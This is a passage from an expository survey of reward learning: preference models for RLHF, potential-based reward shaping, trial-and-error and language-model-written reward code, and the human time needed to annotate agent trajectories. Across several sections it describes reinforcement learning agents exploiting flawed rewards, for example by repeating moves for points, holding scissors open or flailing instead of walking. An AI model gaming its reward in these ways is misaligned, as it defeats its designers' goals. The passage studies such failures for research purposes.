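Summed reward also has a mathematical weakness. Adding the same constant to every step's reward raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. But when attempts can vary in length, the constant can change the agent's behaviour. If the robot gains 1 point per step instead of losing 1, it does best by never delivering the cup, yet comparisons that follow the summed-reward formula can't distinguish the two rewards. Knox and colleagues prove that, with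 unlimited data, comparisons based on regret lead to a reward with the same best policies as the original.

The researchers then tested both models on people. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk learned a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid to make a delivery, collecting coins and avoiding sheep. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the person's actual answer a probability of roughly 54%, 57% and 50%. The regret model fit better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

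The difference was larger in what an agent could learn from the answers. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when the set of comparisons was small, and both models always did when it was large. However, the summed-reward model depended on a second batch of pairs that the researchers had collected specifically to improve its results. Without that batch, it did worse than driving at random.

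*Residual Reward Models* (2025) provides further evidence that people care about more than the total reward. Five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's true total shown above it as a tiebreaker. In some pairs, most of them still chose the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The contractors who favoured any progress towards passing a car in *Enduro* may have been judging in a similar way.

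The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful in a game they barely know. Regret is also harder to compute, because the learner has to estimate the best possible return under every reward function it considers. When luck is involved, the full version of the formula scores only the decision, not how it turned out. If buying a lottery ticket was a bad bet, a clip in which the ticket wins scores no better than one in which it loses, though some people would surely prefer the winning clip.

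### Why the usual formula works anyway

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why a method that assumes people add up rewards succeeds even if they don't. When people judge by regret, a model trained with the usual formula learns the optimal advantage, the quantity $A(s,a)$ in the formula for the Boltzmann-rational expert. It is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones.

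Using the advantage as a reward is technically a mistake, but a fairly harmless one, because the best policies stay the same. It may also make learning easier, since each step's reward already reflects the long-term consequences. A robot that carries the cup the wrong way loses points immediately, rather than only after the delivery has taken too long.

However, a learned advantage contains errors, so the best action in some situations may score slightly above zero. If the scores along a route that returns to its starting point add up to more than zero, the agent can keep gaining reward by repeating the route. Knox and colleagues recommend skipping the reinforcement learning and taking the action with the highest learned advantage in each situation.

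The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Developers usually have people compare single answers, which are clips of one step. They then train the model to maximise the score of each answer on its own, even in a conversation with many turns. This would ignore how an answer affects the rest of the conversation if the score were a reward, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already includes those effects.

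### Changing how people answer

Researchers can also try to get people to make comparisons the way the formula assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game. They displayed each clip's summed reward or regret, taught people to calculate it, or only changed the wording of the question.

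| What the researchers did | People per group | Choices moved towards summed reward? | Choices moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number with each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, tested in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

Displaying the number isn't practical, because it requires the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. Teaching people to calculate regret is practical, but the calculation appears to tire them. People who had learned it in one game reported more trouble concentrating when they moved to another. In that experiment, untrained people fitted the regret model better than trained people fitted the summed-reward model.

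Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" made people's answers follow summed reward slightly more closely. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had similarly told their contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". Their results may therefore depend partly on instructions that made people behave more as the formula assumes.

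The changes usually improved the learned reward function as well. But teaching people to add up rewards produced a comparatively poor one, even though it made their answers fit the formula more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this is because the formula's predictions stay the same when a constant is added to the reward at every step.

The usual formula also treats all the answers as if they came from one person. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) describes each annotator by four numbers: how random their choices are, how much they overweight the end of a clip, how often they answer the wrong way round, and how small a difference must be for them to call it a tie. For the most short-sighted annotators, something that happens ten steps before the end counts about a tenth as much as the last step. Xue and colleagues kept the reward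 model stable by restricting how much its predictions could vary, which recovered much of the performance an existing method lost when annotators disagreed. All 100 of their annotators were programs, so the study doesn't show whether people disagree in these ways.

### Asking for more than a choice

A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit of information. It doesn't show how much better the preferred clip is, or whether either clip is good. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) instead has people rate one clip at a time, for example as bad, neutral or good. The method takes one clip from each category, ranks the clips by predicted return, and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is $(1+0+1)/3 = 0.67$.

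Only the order matters, so the reward model doesn't have to reproduce the scale of anyone's scores, which was the difficulty with exact scores in the 2017 experiments. The categories can also change during training. At first, when everything the agent does is bad, people can distinguish several grades of bad, which the software later merges. In a study with human raters on two simulated robot tasks, the method did better than an earlier one based on ratings, although the raters varied a great deal. The raters also reported that rating took little mental effort.

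Another option is to keep the comparison and also find out how strong the preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes earlier systems in which people move a slider, or sort clips into tiers and say how far apart the tiers are. Its own method infers the strength from metadata recorded with ordinary answers, so people do nothing extra and the method also works on existing datasets.

### Comparing groups of clips

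People can also judge many clips at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a display that arranges clips by similarity, so that a person can select two groups and say which is better. If the groups contain five and eight clips, the software turns the answer into eight pairs. An earlier proposal was to use all possible pairs, 40 in this example, but this often left the policy stuck with mediocre behaviour.

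Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning used both this display and ordinary pairs to teach Hopper to move forward. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs in the same amount of time. Some increase is expected, because one decision about two groups yields several preferences. With groups, 10.8% of the preferences contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% with pairs. Policies trained on the group preferences had a higher average reward, 1,043 against 648, but with ten participants the difference wasn't statistically significant.

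Kompatscher and colleagues also report that groups improved the policy's return by 69%, but this figure comes from simulated users. These users chose which groups to compare by looking at their true rewards, which a real person can't do. When each method received the same number of preferences, the advantage over pairs shrank and was no longer significant.

The display lets people steer the learning. If people always rate standing above lying down early in training, the robot learns to stand still to avoid falling. Someone who can see all the clips can also look for one in which the robot crawls forward and mark it as better than lying still. The researchers used the display to teach Hopper a double backflip from 1,032 preferences. Participants said it gave them more control than choosing between two clips but required more concentration.

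### Asking better questions

A few well-chosen questions can replace many arbitrary ones if the robot already knows roughly what might matter. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with demonstrations in which a person guides a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. The person may keep the arm well away from a laptop but forget about its distance from a bystander. The software detects which features it learned poorly from the demonstrations and discards what it had inferred about them. It then asks the person to compare pairs of movements that differ in those features, and tells them what to pay attention to.

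Twelve people answered ten questions for each of two tasks. Discarding the unreliable inferences and explaining the question each improved the learned reward significantly, and doing both helped more than the two separate gains combined. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

Ten questions are far fewer than the 700 in the 2017 robot experiments, but the problem is also much smaller. The reward is a weighted sum of a few features that the robot has from the start, such as the distance to the laptop. Christiano and colleagues' network had to learn what mattered. Merker and colleagues also told the participants the robot's objectives and gave the software the correct list of poorly taught features. In simulation, where the software had to work out that list itself, its mistakes reduced performance somewhat.

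Directing people's attention to the bystander alone has a drawback, because their answers then don't show how to trade off distance from the bystander against distance from the laptop. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, explanations improved the learned reward for the first few questions and then made it worse. Some participants noticed the problem. One wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature against the others, and another preferred to balance the features without help.

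Better questions may also require different scenes. If the training environment never forces a choice between a short route and a safe one, no pair of clips can reveal which the person prefers. *CRED* (2026) therefore designs the environment as well as the movements. For one navigation task, the researchers told participants that the robot could cross grass but might use more energy there. In their simulations, randomly varying the environment did little to improve one of the older methods, which suggests that scenes have to be chosen to address a particular uncertainty.

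## How is a reward function written?

The simplest reward function gives the agent 1 point if it completed the task and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a sparse reward, because nearly every step gets no reward. If the check for completion is right, a sparse reward matches the goal, but an agent may learn very slowly from it. Suppose a robot has to move six items from a table into a tray, and before training it has a 10% chance of succeeding with each one. The chance that all six end up in the tray is one in a million, so practically every attempt scores 0, and the scores don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

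A dense reward gives points for partial progress. With one point per item, the same robot would average 0.6 points, and some of its first attempts would already score more than others. However, the agent maximises these intermediate points too. If the code adds a point each time an item enters the tray, the robot can keep scoring by lifting a cup out and putting it back until the attempt ends. Adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and it can change which behaviour scores best.

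### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, which says how promising the situation is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

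where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent gains points when its situation improves and loses them when it gets worse.

In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that can move back and forth between four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. Each move between positions loses 1 point, the final move to the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points, while a move back still loses 1. Each trip forward and back therefore earns 1 point, so the bicycle earns the most by repeating it forever and never reaching the goal.

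Now give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. A move forward still earns 2 points, but a move back costs 4, so going forward and back loses 2 points, just as it did before the shaping. Starting from the first position, the totals are:

| Route | Original reward | Bonus for moving forward | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
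| One detour back and forward | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten detours | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The potential adds 9 points to every route, so the order of the routes stays the same. This holds in general because the potentials in the middle cancel. The agent gains each one on arriving in a situation and loses it on leaving. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, all that remains is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

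If every terminal state has a potential of zero, the extra reward adds up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. As Klassen points out, this shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one.

The discount factor in the formula is easy to forget, but leaving it out of $F$ lets the agent gain extra reward by circling again. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, moving from potential 0 to potential 3 and back would give $3 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.3$ extra points.

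For the table, the potential could be the number of items in the tray. The robot then earns a point for putting a cup in and loses it for lifting the cup out. When the attempt ends, the code also has to subtract the points for everything in the tray, so that all endings have the same potential. Which behaviour is best then depends only on the true reward, while the shaping gives the robot earlier feedback on which steps were useful.

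*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. Klassen quotes a case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

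Many hand-written rewards also let an agent collect points without making progress. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes two kinds of shaping. The first rewards the agent at every step for how good its situation is, and the second rewards only improvement. Under the first kind, a robot collects points for as long as its hand hovers next to a cup.

The theorem doesn't specify which potential to use. The ideal potential for each situation is the highest return the agent could still get from it. The shaped reward would then equal the optimal advantage from the previous section, so the agent could act well by looking one step ahead. But a designer who knew those returns wouldn't need to train anything, so in practice the potential is a guess. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, an agent crossing a grid lost 1 point per step, and each move went as intended 80% of the time. They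 set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight steps away had a potential of −10.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proves that this kind of shaping has the same effect as starting the agent's estimates of future reward at the potential instead of at zero. The agent learns faster with a good potential and more slowly with a bad one.

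### How designers work in practice

Designers often use shaping without any such guarantee. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that trained simulated or real cars by reinforcement learning, and at least 13 of them used shaping. Their rewards encouraged cars, for example, to stay near the centre of the lane, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

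The researchers studied ten of the publications closely, partly by writing to their authors. Eight used shaping, and none of these separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" checks whether reward functions score a car that stays parked above one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes, as nearly everyone would. Of the nine reward functions for which both scores could be calculated, seven gave the crash the higher score. It's easy to write such a reward function by accident. If a car earns 1 point for each percent of the route and loses 20 for a collision, crashing halfway scores 30 and staying parked scores 0.

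A bigger penalty fixes this comparison, but the reward can still favour a policy that crashes often. With a penalty of 150, the crash scores −100, but a policy that crashes on half its trips and completes the other half averages 0, the same as staying parked. The penalty would have to be about 10 million points for parking to score as well as a policy that crashes once in 100,000 trips. The researchers roughly estimate that even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving over parking with a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

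One reason to keep the crash penalty low is that an untrained car crashes constantly, and with a huge penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

Eight of the author teams described how they designed their rewards, and all eight used the kind of trial and error that Roy describes, adjusting a weighted sum of terms until the agent drove acceptably. Designers who work this way notice gross failures, which may be why Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the trained cars. But this method also tunes the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training. If the reward is later used to compare algorithms, the one used during tuning has an unfair advantage.

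### Rewards that suit only one learner

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, 22 of whom had used trial and error on their most recent reward function. Seven had seen their agent exploit a loophole and had rewritten the reward to close it.

The experiments used a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent spends 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. The true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

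The researchers tested 5,196 such functions with a simple learning algorithm, Q-learning, and ranked them by the true score the agents accumulated during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked them again. They also tested 107 human-written reward functions with different algorithms, including three that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

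| What changed | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate, from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, from PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, from PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |

At a correlation of 0.07, a reward function that beats another under the first setting has only about a 53% chance of beating it under the second. One hand-written function averaged a score of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Because the score covers all of training, a low score can mean that the agent learned slowly rather than that it learned the wrong thing. The task score without shaping was the best reward for both PPO and A2C.

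Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, design a reward for the same game. Each had an hour to choose the four numbers, an algorithm and its settings. The designers of the ten best agents received a bonus. Participants tried about four reward functions on average. Nearly all of them (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain score.

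Fifty-three percent of the final reward functions were wrong, meaning that the best policy under them did not get the best true score in at least one layout of the grid. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners.

The study also tested for overfitting, where a participant tunes the reward to one algorithm at the expense of others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of the three standard neural-network algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. This test is fairly loose, since a reward that suits the participant's own algorithm can fail it because of just one other algorithm. The finding that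 half of the rewards were wrong doesn't depend on the choice of algorithm, and is more worrying for such a simple game.

Most participants (83%) chose rewards by judging how good each situation was in itself. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, −1 for being both, which they considered worst, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. Under this reward function, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking. The agent collects 0.3 on most steps there, whereas on the way to the food it may get thirsty and lose a point per step. The participant ranked the situations sensibly but didn't consider how the rewards add up over 200 steps. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

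Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that defines the task and stays fixed, and another that the designer may tune freely as a setting of the learning algorithm.

### Designing for one environment at a time

Tuning by hand is also difficult because a change that corrects the behaviour in one environment can break it in another, as the opposite-corner layout shows. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let designers write a separate reward for each environment, and software then infers a common reward from them. The software treats each separate reward as evidence, assuming that the behaviour the reward produces in its own environment would also score well under the true reward.

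In user studies with a grid game and a robot arm, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them. In new environments, the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour was also 69.8% smaller. The method helped most when each environment contained only some of the things that matter, such as a fragile vase in one room and a person in another. Participants in the grid game were shown the desired path and asked to find weights that reproduced it, so that part of the study measured the difficulty of tuning weights but not of deciding what the robot should do.

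### Reward code from a language model

A language model can take over the drafting and revising. *Eureka* (2023) introduced the method on which many later systems build. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, records one round of it on a simulated robot arm that has to press a button:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the source code of the environment, and writes eight reward functions in Python. Any reward that came with the environment stays hidden from it.
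2. A standard algorithm trains one policy on each reward function for a million steps.
3. The software measures how often each policy presses the button. The best one succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did.
4. The software keeps the best reward function and reports to the language model how each of its terms, such as reaching for the button and pressing it, developed during training. The model writes a revised version, and the next round begins.

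The same model wrote all eight functions from the same prompt, so the gap between 89% and 0% shows why the method trains a policy on each candidate instead of relying on a single draft. *Eureka* notes that the first draft may also fail to run.

People still have to supply the measure of success in step 3, but this can be a sparse reward, which is much easier to write than a dense one. In effect, the language model searches for shaping that helps the agent succeed on the sparse reward, and computing time replaces the designer's hours of trial and error.

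Later systems change individual steps. CARD saves training time by first checking whether a new reward function scores earlier successes above earlier failures. REvolve keeps a population of reward functions and combines them, whereas Eureka keeps only the best one. Text2Reward can revise its code in response to a person's written comments on a video. RDA uses a model that can interpret images to rate frames from each attempt, instead of relying on a measure of success.

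Language models can also write reward terms that sound right but do harm. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases with simulated robot hands. In a pot-lifting task, a model added a reward for the pot's upward speed, and the noisy signal made learning collapse. In a scissors task, a model rewarded openness, and the agent held the scissors slightly open to collect points without finishing the task. A potential-based version of the scissors term would have rewarded the opening only once.

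One system learns in advance which reward terms contribute to success, so that a language model can write a reward for a new task without revising it. On unseen tasks, it performed as well as systems that revise their rewards. It still depends on trial and error, because it learns from many policies trained on differently weighted rewards.

### Which refinements help

Each of these systems came with its own tests, so it was hard to tell which ideas mattered. A benchmark called BIRD implements 14 published methods in a common framework. The researchers compared six of them on 21 simulated tasks from four suites: Meta-World (a robot arm handling objects), MuJoCo (simple moving bodies), Assistax (a robot caring for a patient) and HumanoidBench (a humanoid that has to walk or crawl). Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search ran for five rounds of eight candidate rewards and so trained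 40 policies, except that CARD trained only four. On HumanoidBench, a search took about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

REvolve did best overall, although RDA beat it on HumanoidBench. No other method consistently beat the rest. CARD did worse, but by less than one might expect given that it had only a tenth of the training. Later rounds improved results less and less, probably because the language model mostly adjusted the weights of existing reward terms.

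To see what revision achieves, the researchers compared the generated rewards with the benchmarks' hand-written ones, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. From the first round, the generated rewards were much closer to the hand-written ones than random rewards were. Revision did not bring them closer overall, and closeness did not predict how well the policies performed. This fits Booth and colleagues' finding that a reward's usefulness depends heavily on the learner.

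The researchers then switched on 30 individual design choices, one at a time, in three of the methods. Across nine tasks, only four clearly helped:

- testing the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the final version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking candidates by whether the policy completed the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of the exchange

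The other 26 had small or inconsistent effects. They include tips on reward design, splitting the task into subtasks, and reporting on each term of the reward separately, which is part of Eureka's revision step. The study covered only nine tasks, so some of these may still help in particular settings. The researchers also built two methods of their own by adding a few simple choices to RDA, after trying only 24 combinations. These came first and second overall, even in a ranking without the tasks used to develop them. The second-placed method did not use the benchmark scores during its search.

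### Whether a high score means good behaviour

Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of the trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They rated how fully the robot had completed the task and how natural its behaviour looked, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected a robot to do it. The correlations between their ratings and the benchmark scores varied greatly:

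| Suite | Completion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| MuJoCo | 0.57 | not rated |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | nearly all at the minimum |
| All suites | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The low figures for Assistax and HumanoidBench seem to have opposite causes. On Assistax, the raters gave higher marks than the benchmark did, because the camera often didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient in the right place. On HumanoidBench, they gave much lower marks, because the written reward gave points for upright forward movement that neither rater considered walking.

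Of the 67 HumanoidBench policies in the study, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and all nine looked unnatural to the raters. Some flailed their limbs. To check whether the learning algorithm was the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned rewards comparable to those of the learned policies, so the problem is in the reward function.

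An odd gait may not matter much in a simulation, but on Assistax a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force. That is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Such failures were a minority. Across all suites, raters gave low marks for naturalness to only 11 of the 75 clips they rated highly for completion.

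Both raters helped write the paper, and few clips had ratings from both. On those clips, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. People who agree on whether a robot finished its task may therefore still disagree on whether it did so acceptably, which makes naturalness harder to put into a reward. The humanoids were an exception, since 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

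Claude Opus 5 also judged completion, as it does in methods like RDA that have no measure of success. It was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies, but on the best ones its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for the human raters. Such a judge is therefore least reliable when a search has to choose between good policies.

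## How much human time does annotating trajectories take?

A person can compare two short clips in a few seconds but may need two working days to label every step of a long computer task. The time depends on the recording's length and on what the annotator has to decide.

### A few seconds per comparison

The contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues took an average of 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so each experiment with human labels needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Teaching a one-legged robot to backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of it.

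The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game take about five hours and cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage. A day of training cost about $25 in computing. Because the two costs were so close, the researchers saw little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons further. The labour was cheap because people judged less than 1% of the agent's experience, and the reward model scored the rest.

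### Sixteen hours per trajectory

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, a project at the chip maker Nvidia, had people annotate agents that operate Linux desktops. In one task, the agent has to build a spreadsheet with a chart, write a report that refers to it, and make a matching presentation. A language model splits each task into subgoals (9.2 on average), and people correct the list. An average recording has 55 steps, each with a screenshot, the agent's reasoning and its action. For every step, the annotator records:

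- which subgoal the agent was working on
- whether that subgoal was feasible on this computer
- whether the step made progress towards it
- whether the step completed it

If the agent clicks "New Slide" and a slide appears where the task requires one, the step makes progress and completes the subgoal. Checking afterward that the slide is there usually counts as no progress under the guidelines.

Annotating the 305 tasks took over 5,000 person-hours, or about 16 hours per task, and produced 67,264 labels. Annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, depending on the number of steps. The average is about four and a half minutes per label, more than 50 times as long as one of the 2017 comparisons took. The 5,000 hours presumably include the time of the reviewers, who also label every step.

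Much of the effort goes into quality control. The annotators had at least a bachelor's degree and six months' experience of similar work. They also had to pass tests in English and Linux and complete two sample tasks, which the recruiters checked against reference answers. At first, an experienced reviewer was supposed to comment on each annotator's labels, but the recordings were too long to do this thoroughly. Now the reviewer labels the whole recording before seeing the annotator's labels, and the software highlights the differences. If the two disagree on more than 5% of the steps, the annotator has to rework the task. Annotators may not use language models.

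### Measuring agreement

The share of labels on which two people agree can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. In *OSWorld-Pro*, only 10.6% of steps complete a subgoal. Two people who said "completed" at random, each 10.6% of the time, would still agree on 81% of steps. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which the two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example $p_e$ is 0.81, so the two people would have to agree on about 99% of steps to reach a kappa of 0.94.

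Wang and colleagues compared annotators' labels for subgoal, progress, feasibility and completion with those of reviewers who had not yet seen them. Kappa was 0.99 for the subgoal, 0.87 for progress and 0.85 for feasibility. These values are very high, but the labelling rules guarantee some of the agreement. For example, if both people mark a subgoal as infeasible, they must also both answer "no" to progress and completion. The team had also discarded tasks with unclear goals before labelling began.

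### Where people disagree

People usually agree fairly well on whether an agent succeeded. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students watched agents operate phones and agreed on success or failure 88.4% of the time. Since about half the attempts succeeded, that corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.77. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports kappas of 0.77 to 0.88 on whether computer-use agents had fully completed their tasks.

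Agreement can be much lower when people have to say where an attempt went wrong. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked 22 master's and doctoral students to find the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. In one case, a travel-planning agent read a hotel's nightly price as the total for two nights, and later corrected a different mistake in the budget but not this one. An annotator has to trace such an error back to its source and ignore the steps that merely repeat it.

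The recordings averaged 156 steps. Two annotators chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. With so many steps to choose from, 40% is far better than chance. Still, what an agent learned from being trained to avoid the blamed step would often depend on who the annotator was.

The critical error seems harder to identify in long recordings. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 for the critical error in short customer-service tasks and 0.67 in long coding tasks. The second figure overstates agreement because it excludes 24 of the 110 coding runs, on which no two of the three annotators chose the same step.

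Annotators also disagree when they sort failures into types. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students classified 50 unsafe trajectories. They matched the final labels about 85% of the time on the source of the risk and on the harm, but only 60% to 72% of the time on how the agent had failed. The two researchers who labelled 185 computer-use trajectories for *LocalLSTC* (2026) agreed 87.6% of the time on whether any label applied, but chose exactly the same set of labels for only 63.2% of trajectories.

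Even comparisons can be difficult if the clips don't show what matters. In *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people compared successful attempts by agents to book a taxi and chose the more efficient one. When the attempts differed in how many messages the agent sent to the customer, two annotators agreed on all 17 pairs. When they differed only in the number of background operations, such as map searches, the annotators agreed on 78.3% of 23 pairs. An extra search may be a waste of time or a sensible check before booking.

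*OSWorld-Pro* avoids several of these difficulties. Its annotators answer narrow questions about one step at a time, using a fixed list of subgoals and detailed rules, and they have many hours to do it. Finding a root cause, by contrast, requires judging the whole recording, including which later steps went wrong only because of an earlier error. The studies differ in length, training and questions, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

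### Judging every attempt by hand

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than a test set of 305 tasks does. Suppose an agent makes 64 attempts at each of 800 tasks, or 51,200 attempts. At *OSWorld-Pro*'s rate, labelling them would take about 840,000 hours. The 25 people who worked on that project would need about 17 years if each worked 2,000 hours a year.

Less detailed annotation is much faster. According to *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), experts took about 31 minutes to diagnose failures in recordings averaging 33 steps, and 14 minutes for recordings averaging 8 steps. Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, checked recordings of agents that monitor industrial equipment for hallucinations, meaning claims or actions that the evidence didn't support. This took a reviewer 8 to 12 minutes per recording. The same 51,200 attempts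 would need:

| Annotation | Time per attempt | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Four labels for every step | about 16 hours | 840,000 |
| Diagnosis of a 33-step recording | 31 minutes | 26,000 |
| Check for hallucinations | 8 to 12 minutes | 7,000 to 10,000 |

Even the fastest of these would keep several people busy for a year. The work also has to be repeated. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAADBench* that recordings reflect the models that produced them, so new models make the old recordings and their labels less useful. This happens faster with an agent in training, because the agent keeps changing.

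### Reducing the human time

The first way to save time is to label a sample and train a reward model to score the rest. Labelling 1% of the 51,200 attempts would mean 512 recordings, which at 16 hours each would still take over 8,000 hours. The 2017 experiments took little human time because they combined sampling with clips people could judge in seconds. Short clips are enough to judge a robot's gait, but a two-second clip of someone editing a spreadsheet rarely shows whether the edit was right.

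A project can also use fewer annotators per trajectory. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, one annotator labels each trajectory, a second labels only a 30% sample of those from three of the agents, and a third settles any disagreements. The sample is enough to estimate how reliable the labels are without having two people label every trajectory.

Some tasks can be built so that a program can label the trajectories without a person. Ma and colleagues assemble tasks from small puzzles with known answers, such as arithmetic problems and short pieces of code. Each puzzle's answer feeds into the next, so the program can check every action. They labelled 5,200 trajectories this way. The method only works for tasks with known intermediate answers, so it can't label recordings of ordinary office work.

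Most recent projects instead have a language model draft the labels and people correct them. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 trajectories of coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps in total, and considered fully manual annotation too expensive. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each trajectory and cited evidence for them. Two people then read the complete trajectory, checked the evidence and decided on every label. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94.

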